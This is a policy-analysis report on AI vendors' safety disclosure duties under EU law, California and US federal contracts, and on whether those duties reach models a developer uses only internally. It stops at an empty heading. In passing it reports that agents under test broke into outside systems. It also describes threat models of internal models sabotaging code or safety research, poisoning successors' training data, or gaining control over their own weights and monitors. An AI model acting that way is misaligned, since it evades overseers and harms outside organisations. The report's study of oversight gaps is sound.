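# Safety disclosure duties for AI vendors, and whether they should cover systems used only inside the developer

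## What disclosure duties are, and why internal systems can fall outside them

A safety disclosure duty legally requires a company to tell someone outside it about the risks, tests and limits of what it makes. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have had such duties for decades, and the European Union and several US states have now written them for artificial intelligence. These duties apply to developers, which train AI models, and to vendors, which supply models or systems built on them to anyone outside the company, whether or not they charge. Anthropic and OpenAI are both developers and vendors.

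Most of these duties begin when the vendor supplies the product. But developers also use models internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The duties may not apply to these models until after internal use has begun, or may never apply.

### The four parts of a duty

Every disclosure duty settles who must disclose, what they must disclose, to whom, and on what trigger, meaning the event that makes the duty begin. The recipient can be the buyer, a regulator or the public, and current law has examples of each:

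- Buyer: under the EU's AI Act, the vendor of a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) must give documentation on its capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own products.
- Regulator: under California's frontier AI law, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.
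- Public: the same California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, a category that starts at 10^26 computing operations of training.

The EU documentation and the California transparency report become due only when the model reaches outsiders. The incident report does not depend on release, since an incident can happen in a model that has never been used outside the developer. A calendar date can also trigger a duty, as it does for the confidential summaries of internal use that California requires from the largest developers.

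Whether a disclosure duty covers internal systems also depends on who must receive the disclosure. A system used only inside the developer has no buyer, so a duty owed only to buyers cannot cover it, whatever event triggers the duty. A duty owed to regulators or the public can cover it if lawmakers choose a trigger other than release.

### Why product law starts with the sale

Product law ties disclosure to the sale partly because the buyer cannot inspect the product. A hospital that licenses a model sees neither the training data nor the full results of the vendor's safety tests, and a week of trial use is unlikely to expose a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand queries. The vendor knows more and has a commercial motive to withhold the most damaging information.

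A regulator can also see the sale, which has a date and a named product, and outside information follows it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors, all of which reach a regulator whether or not the company discloses anything.

Neither reason applies to a system used only inside the developer. The developer is its own customer and already has the test results, so there is no uninformed buyer to protect, and there is no visible event. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to three assumptions that AI rules inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the developer, and that obligations begin when a product enters the market.

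Any case for disclosure about in-house systems therefore has to rest on harm to people who are not customers, or not yet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how they could be harmed. A model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, or that an attacker has compromised, could plant exploitable flaws in code, manipulate safety research or poison the training data of its successor, which the developer might then sell.

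In some other fields, oversight begins before a product is sold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Kwon and Casper cite both as cases where regulators get information early, while the risks are still poorly understood.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

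Internal deployment means, roughly, using a model or system inside the company that developed it. It differs from development, when the model or system is not yet doing the work it was built for. Researchers disagree about whether the term should cover a model that outsiders can also use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, leaves such models out. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use the same test, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) applies it to models as well as systems.

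Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and define an internally deployed model as any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the developer, even if customers can buy it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

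Suppose a developer has three models. It sells a coding model, which its own researchers also use to write training software. It has not released the other two, a research model that runs experiments for the next generation of models and an office model that only sorts invoices. The exclusive definition covers the research and office models, while the privileged-task definition covers the research and coding models.

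The office model matters little here. Stix and colleagues confine their report to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, and Charnock and colleagues expect that a model available only to its developer will very likely end up on privileged tasks anyway. The main disagreement is over the coding model. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders want to know how much autonomy a model has inside the company, what controls surround it and how far it has automated research, and that this information matters just as much if the model is also on sale. They keep "unreleased models" as a separate class with its own risk, which is that outsiders struggle to judge how capable such a model is and therefore what a thief could do with it.

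The two definitions may be closer than they look. Stix and colleagues define the deployment of *systems*, which include the model and what surrounds it, such as prompts and retrieval databases. A model already on sale could therefore count as an exclusively internal system once engineers have fitted it with internal tools. But someone would have to decide how much refitting makes a new system, and a developer would have every reason to say that its own refitting was not enough. The privileged-task definition avoids that argument, but it is broad enough to cover a developer's everyday use of its own public product for engineering work. The California and New York statutes refer to "internal use" of a frontier model without requiring that the model be unreleased, so they are closer to Charnock and colleagues on this point.

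### How an internal system can differ from the product

Two systems built on the same model can pose quite different risks. Before release, a vendor typically trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage restrictions. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that safeguards are looser internally because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers and the company controls the environment. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, which creates pressure to weaken them, and that a company has weaker reputational and commercial incentives to make a tool safe when no customer sees it.

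Internal systems can also have broader access than those customers use. A customer reaches the model through a metered, logged interface with limited permissions. An internal system may read the company's proprietary code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. Staff may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or change which tools it can use. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that, without set boundaries, such a system could have permissions over its own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) or over the mechanisms that oversee it.

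Developers also modify internal systems constantly. Vendors keep a released version fairly stable because customers build on it, but there is no such pressure inside the company. Engineers can fine-tune a system on the company's own codebase, connect it to other models, and create variants for different jobs that then develop separately. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its capabilities may have shifted substantially, though no single adjustment looked important.

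It is hard to establish how much of this describes real systems. Stix and colleagues called their own account speculative in April 2025 and found no public evidence about what access internal systems have. Company documents have since added a little detail, and they suggest that internal systems may have different safeguards rather than simply fewer. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before it deployed its Claude Mythos Preview model widely among staff. Anthropic also claims that an automated monitor checks every action of the AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) on its main internal platform before the action takes effect. An internal system can therefore lack the refusals that guard against malicious customers but have monitors that guard against the model itself. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's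 word for what these safeguards are.

### How much developers rely on these systems

The most detailed public numbers come from one company's reports about itself. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. The self-reported results, as given in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, were these:

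- Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.
- AI either led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work.
- About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The research group Epoch AI developed the scale, on which "led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic reported no measured area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

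The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* took its figure, also self-reported, from a paper Anthropic published in June 2026. The article added that human review of all that code had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and other companies have no standard method for producing a comparable number. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's own warning about using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% and 80% figures cover Claude's work as a whole, so they measure internal deployment in Charnock and colleagues' wide sense and do not isolate what unreleased models did.

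One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That number is also self-reported, since it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR itself estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The two estimates are of different quantities, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat staff impressions as a measure of the company's overall speed. Readers also cannot retrace much of the reasoning, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),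 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

### Before sale, alongside sale, never sold

What a release-triggered duty covers depends on whether the model ever reaches the market, and when.

A developer may use a model internally before selling it. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before release, and Anthropic has disclosed that staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. A disclosure duty tied to release applies to such a model only after internal use has begun. If the model damaged something or helped to train a successor during that period, this happened before any release report was due.

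A developer may also sell one version of a model and use another internally. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, according to a company statement that Charnock and colleagues quote. In such cases a public report may well exist, but it describes the product, including its refusals and permissions, and may not mention that a differently configured copy has access to the training run.

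Or the developer may never sell the model at all. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool for generating software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. The start-up Safe Superintelligence may be a more consequential case. The only product it has announced is a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that every model it builds before that will very likely stay inside the company. A duty that starts at release would never apply to such models, however capable they become.

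Outsiders often cannot tell whether an unreleased model will ever be sold. METR's assessment of Anthropic mentions three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026, and one from 2022. Anthropic will probably never sell the 2022 model, since it is still unreleased after four years. The three recent ones could reach customers within months or stay internal for good, and Anthropic may not have decided which.

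## What sellers of AI must disclose under EU law and US federal contracts

The EU's AI Act contains the widest set of disclosure duties for AI vendors. US federal agencies use their contracts for buying language models to ask for a shorter list of documents.

The Act places most of these duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model or system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. For general-purpose models, the duties apply once the provider places the model on the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, defines this as first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Other wording in the Act determines whether the same articles apply to a model that its developer never sells.

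EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to supply some documents, and it requires more from providers of the most powerful models. A company that sells a finished system for a high-risk use, such as hiring, must supply a separate set. As of December 2026, the European Commission can enforce the duties on models, but the duties on high-risk systems have not yet begun.

### Documents for every general-purpose model

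The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, lists four duties that apply to all these providers. Each provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

The technical documentation is the fullest of these documents, though few people ever see it. Article 53 requires it to cover the training and testing process and the results of evaluation. Annex XI sets further minimum contents:

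- the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and its number of parameters
- how the provider trained it, and the reasons for the main design choices
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- how much computing power the training took, and its known or estimated energy consumption

The provider must keep this documentation up to date but hands it over only if asked by a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The regulators must treat it as confidential.

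Companies that build the model into their own products receive a shorter document from the provider. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets its minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the formats of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the data. The list omits safety test results. Article 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the information to give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. But the Act does not specify how much test data that takes, and the provider can invoke trade secrets.

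The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, offers providers a standard way to comply. Its Transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, covers the documentation required of all providers. The chapter includes a form showing which facts go to the AI Office, which to national authorities and which to builders. Signatories also agree to answer a builder's request for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

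Of the four, only the training summary has to be public. The Commission presented a template for it on 24 July 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes template for suppliers of general AI models*). Providers use it to list the main datasets and the web domains from which they took the most content. The summary mostly helps copyright holders find out whether their work went into the model, and it includes very little about what the model can do or how it fails.

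Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the document for those who build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

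Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers usually plan their computing budgets before training starts, so this notification can fall due long before release. The Commission says the duty starts when providers know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the notification contains little about safety. It must show that the model meets the threshold, and the provider may add arguments that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

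Article 55 sets out the substantive duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its original wording. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For these models, Annex XI requires additional technical documentation describing the provider's evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing, and any later adjustments such as alignment training.

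The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses are absent from the definition, so an AI agent that escaped from a test environment and damaged nothing might not meet it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, is more specific. It names serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, and sets deadlines for a first report:

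- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

These periods run from the point at which the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

### The Model Report

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter also give the AI Office a Model Report, which is the most detailed account of a model's risks that any EU rule produces. It contains:

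- a description of the model, including its capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, how the provider trained it and how the provider intends it to behave
- how the provider has used the model and expects it to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models
- the provider's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the safety margin it allowed, and the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold
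- the methods and results of its evaluations, with samples of inputs and outputs, and the safeguards it adopted
- reports by independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none

The Code requires a provider to submit its report by the time it places the model on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim report then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The provider must update the report when the reasoning in it weakens, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models on sale.

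In the description of use, a developer that sells a model must tell the AI Office if it also uses that model to build the next one. But this disclosure isn't due until the sale, which may come after months of internal use.

The public receives much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive passages and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

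Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the Commission. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signing matters particularly for outside testing, because the specific commitment to use independent evaluators is in the Code, which allows exceptions. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but does not specify that outsiders must do it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, nevertheless described testing by external experts as an obligation of the Act, in remarks carried by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

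### What buyers of high-risk systems must receive

A separate part of the Act covers finished systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement.

Article 13 entitles the buyer of such a system to instructions for use, and it requires more information about performance than Annex XII does. The seller must state the accuracy it found in testing and the metrics it used. It must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions also explain how to interpret the output, what human oversight the system needs, and how to maintain it and keep its logs.

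The seller writes longer technical documentation for the authorities before it supplies the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* starts with the system's purpose, versions and connections to other hardware and software. Later parts cover the development process, test reports, risk management and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. A national authority can demand this file, and the seller must keep it for ten years.

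The seller must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The deadline is generally 15 days after the seller becomes aware of the incident, but two days if it involves critical infrastructure and ten if someone dies. Most high-risk systems on the list of sensitive purposes must also be registered in a publicly searchable EU database, and most of those entries include the instructions for use.

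None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, came into force. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawmakers wanted the technical standards and support measures to be ready first, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes AI used in employment among the systems with the December 2027 date.

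A smaller duty did start on time in August 2026. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI system, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It does not require providers to disclose anything about the system's risks or tests.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

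The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases in March 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

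The Commission used the new powers within weeks. It sent the first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes the requests in more detail. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Some of these companies may not have been in breach, because models from before August 2025 have a later deadline, but the number suggests that many had done little while the duty carried no penalty.

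Providers of general-purpose models must answer the AI Office's requests for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for a fine if it doesn't. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which could make them sound optional. Companies may decline to answer a simple request about some finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

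AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. ECO reports that the Commission then sent both companies a second round of questions on 6 November. According to a press report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

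Explaining these questions, Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a weakness in incident reporting, because companies cannot report incidents they have missed, however heavy the fine. Regulators would need some way to find incidents themselves, or rules on how closely companies must monitor their own systems.

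The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders make a similar complaint about the rest of the system. According to Uuk's list, they include the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate a model directly, so building that capacity would largely mean adding staff and technical means.

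By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### What a seller must give a US federal agency

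The US has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act, but the government is a large customer and can set conditions for what it buys. On 11 December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum on buying large language models. It carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Its two principles are that models should answer factual questions truthfully and be ideologically neutral.

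Agencies must request four things from any seller of a language model:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, a document that often summarises the training process, the known risks and safeguards, and the scores on standard tests
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, which can be as simple as a shared inbox

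The card is the only one of the four likely to contain much about safety. OMB describes what such cards often include but doesn't prescribe their contents, so the agency largely receives whatever the developer chose to write. If the planned use warrants it, the agency can also ask about the model's system-level instructions, content filters, bias tests and their methods, training done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government, including US states. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring sellers to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights.

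The memorandum also covers language models inside other software and sales through resellers. OMB acknowledges that the information available in those cases depends on whether the original developer cooperates. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them too. Agencies also need not request documents about AI that a contractor chooses to use for administrative purposes while carrying out a contract.

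OMB addresses one kind of in-house system, language models that agencies build themselves. An agency that builds one must consider whether to apply the memorandum, and OMB expects the agency to document training, evaluation, controls and user feedback. That documentation stays within government.

New solicitations have had to include contract terms on the two principles since the day OMB issued the memorandum. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, before exercising an option to extend. OMB said that the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, was developing sample transparency terms. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* advised contractors to review new clauses carefully. A seller has to check the exact wording of its own solicitation and contract, since an agency may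 have added duties beyond the four minimum items.

Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticised OMB's approach for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB's text supports both criticisms. An agency can request the results of the vendor's bias tests, but OMB does not require anyone to repeat the tests.

### Duties under statute and under contract

An EU provider must supply the required documents even if no customer asks for them, and a customer cannot waive that requirement on the regulator's behalf. In the US, OMB's memorandum binds federal agencies, which pass its requirements to sellers through contracts. A company that does not sell to the government does not have to disclose anything to it under these rules.

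The remedies also differ. A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine based on worldwide turnover, including sales unrelated to the breach. Under OMB's guidance, agencies should label the disclosure terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The seller's main risk is therefore losing its government business. A seller that lies could also face penalties under the False Claims Act, which covers materially false statements made to obtain federal money.

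Contract terms can take effect faster than legislation. OMB's terms applied to new purchases less than five months after the executive order of July 2025. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but buyers of stand-alone high-risk systems will wait until December 2027 for their instructions. The executive can also drop contract terms quickly, and the memorandum expires two years after it was issued unless OMB extends it.

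Statute and contract can also work together. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on what information and technical access the seller will get, but it leaves much of the agreement's content to the companies.

### A recruitment tool built on another firm's model

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code of Practice sells a general-purpose model with systemic risk. An Irish company uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a Spanish supermarket chain buys the tool. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, so the tool is high-risk.

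| Document | From | To | Does the public see it? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Developer | Public | Yes | August 2025 |
| Technical documentation of the model | Developer | AI Office or national authority, on request | No | August 2025 |
| Notification of systemic risk | Developer | Commission | Only the model's place on a list | August 2025 |
| Model Report | Developer | AI Office | At most a summary | August 2025, through the Code |
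| Information for builders | Developer | Irish company | Not necessarily | August 2025 |
| Technical documentation of the tool | Irish company | National authority, on request | No | December 2027 |
| Instructions for use | Irish company | Supermarket chain | Yes, through the EU database | December 2027 |
| Notice that AI helps to decide on applications | Supermarket chain | Applicants | Only the applicants | December 2027 |

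The developer gives most information about the model's risks only to the AI Office. The Irish company never receives the Model Report. It has to work from the builders' document, which need not include test results, and then measure how accurately the tool ranks applicants itself. It includes those measurements in the instructions for use. From December 2027, the supermarket chain should therefore know how well the tool performs, but may know little about the underlying model.

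Suppose the recruitment tool systematically ranks women with career breaks below equally qualified men. If this breaches EU equality law, it counts as a serious incident, and the Irish company must report it to the Spanish authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the company believes the developer withheld information it owed about the model's limits, it can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for companies in this position. Two authorities are involved because the model and the tool come from different firms. According to Mondaq, the AI Office would supervise both if the developer had also built the tool.

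A rejected applicant sees the least. She can read the training summary now. From December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will also let her read the database entry, require the supermarket chain to tell her that it used the tool, and let her ask the chain to explain the tool's role in the decision. Before then, data protection law may help her in some cases.

If a US federal agency bought the same tool, OMB's memorandum would apply because the product contains a language model, and the agency would ask the Irish company for the four items. The company could write the user guide and set up the feedback inbox itself, but would need to get the acceptable use policy and model card from the model's developer. The agency could therefore have a summary of the model's known risks in December 2026, a year before the Spanish buyer has a right to the instructions for the tool.

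## Whether EU law covers models used only inside the developer

The AI Act probably covers some AI used only by its developer, but how much is unclear. The Act expressly applies to a company that puts an AI *system* into service for its own use in the EU. It has no such wording for general-purpose *models*, although the duties that matter most for powerful internal AI, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models. The main dispute is therefore whether a model becomes subject to those duties once its developer builds it into a tool for staff.

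In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) builds on an earlier memorandum from Apollo Research to argue at length that the Act could apply to internal deployment in general, with a narrow exception for scientific research. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns that companies cannot assume that in-house models are out of scope. Other lawyers read the same text as generally leaving such models out.

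### What the articles cover

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that do either of two things with an AI system in the EU, place it on the market or put it into service. For a general-purpose model it names only placing on the market. Article 3 defines the terms:

- Placing on the market, under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.
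- Putting into service, in Article 3(11), means supplying an AI system for first use, either directly to whoever will deploy it or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose.

The words "for own use" make it hard to exclude in-house systems. Pistillo reads "supply" as making available, so a developer that gives an internal tool to staff in an EU office puts that tool into service. The tool's intended purpose is whatever the developer built it to do, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users are employees or customers.

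But being within the Act's scope does not oblige a company to disclose much. Suppose a developer builds a tool to rank applicants for its own jobs. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the developer would have to write the same technical documentation as a company that sells such a tool. An internal agent that writes training code, however, serves none of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, so the rules on systems would require very little disclosure about it. Only the rules on models would require a substantial account of its risks.

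### How a model inside a system could count as marketed

Pistillo's most persuasive argument relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. It goes as follows:

1. A developer has a general-purpose model that it wants its staff to use.
2. To make the model useful, the developer adds other components, such as an interface, tools and access to its code. The result is an AI system. Even a user interface can be enough, as *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains.
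3. The developer makes the system available to staff in the EU, and so puts it into service for its own use.
4. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
5. The duties on general-purpose models then apply through Article 2(1)(a), even though no customer has received anything.

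If this is right, few internal models would fall outside the law. A model can do little work without tools and permissions, so developers nearly always build it into a system before they rely on it. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that the agent had made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of those Gemini models.

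Pistillo also argues from consistency. If the Act did not cover internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones. This argument is weaker because, as he acknowledges in a footnote, the Act can cover a system without covering the model inside it. Duties for the most capable internal AI would then be lighter, which is odd, but the Act generally treats models more lightly than high-risk systems.

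Pistillo also considers a broader reading, under which a developer places a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. The definition covers supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, and the EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation uses a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. He doubts this reading would prevail, because it would leave almost no difference between placing a model on the market and putting it into service.

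### The case against coverage

The simplest objection is that the legislators named two triggers for systems and only one for models in Article 2(1)(a), where they could have added internal use of a model if they had wanted it to count. Zhang Ying makes a related argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the Commission's first information requests. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. Zhang regards the possible exclusion of models still being tested internally as a structural gap in the Act.

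Pistillo's argument also depends heavily on recital 97. Under EU case law that he cites, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A court could accept recital 97 as an explanation of what "placed on the market" means, or decide that it adds a trigger that the legislators left out of Article 2.

The recital's wording gives some support to each side. It provides that the duties on models should "continue to apply in addition to those for AI systems", which suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of a company that sells a chatbot and claims it has not sold the underlying model. But the recital also covers systems put into service, a term that Article 3(11) defines to include own use. A court would therefore have to read that term more narrowly in the recital than in the articles to exclude in-house systems.

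### The exemption for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains an exemption under which the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

The law firm Weil relies on this passage in its client guide *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), which answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to a model used only internally. In the guide's examples, a model that helps employees draft internal reports is out of scope, but a financial technology company's model that makes investment recommendations is in scope even if only staff use it, because client services depend on it and it influences what happens to clients.

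The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restate the exemption as a rule about which internal uses are covered. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to supplying outsiders with a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support his broad reading, but quotes only the words about internal processes. The full example, with its conditions, gives much less support to the idea that any business use is enough. The guidelines also repeat the recital's sentence about models built into systems, without explaining whether it applies to a system that only staff use.

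Neither the recital nor the guidelines define "essential". If a model writes most of the code for a developer's next product, the developer could argue that the model is not essential because, without it, engineers would write the code more slowly. A regulator could reply that the company now has no realistic way of shipping the product without the model. The regulator's argument gets stronger as developers hand more work to their models, and some developers already say that models write most of their code.

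The exemption may not apply to the most powerful models. Immediately after setting it out, recital 97 states that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potentially significant negative effects. The natural reading is that the exemption does not cover these models, since the sentence would otherwise add little. Weil's guide does not mention this sentence when it answers the question about internal use, so its answer of "generally, no" is more reliable for a bank with a modest in-house model than for a frontier developer.

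The sentence about systemic risk does not settle the whole dispute, because a developer can argue that "relevant obligations" means those that the articles already impose, and that Article 2(1)(a) still requires the model to be on the market. The best case for coverage therefore uses the recital's sentence about systems to treat the model as placed on the market, and its sentence about systemic risk to remove the exemption.

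The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission committed to reviewing the guidelines as technology and the market change. Andrš still treated the scope of the Act as an open question in September 2026, after the July amendments and the start of enforcement.

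### Testing the research exceptions

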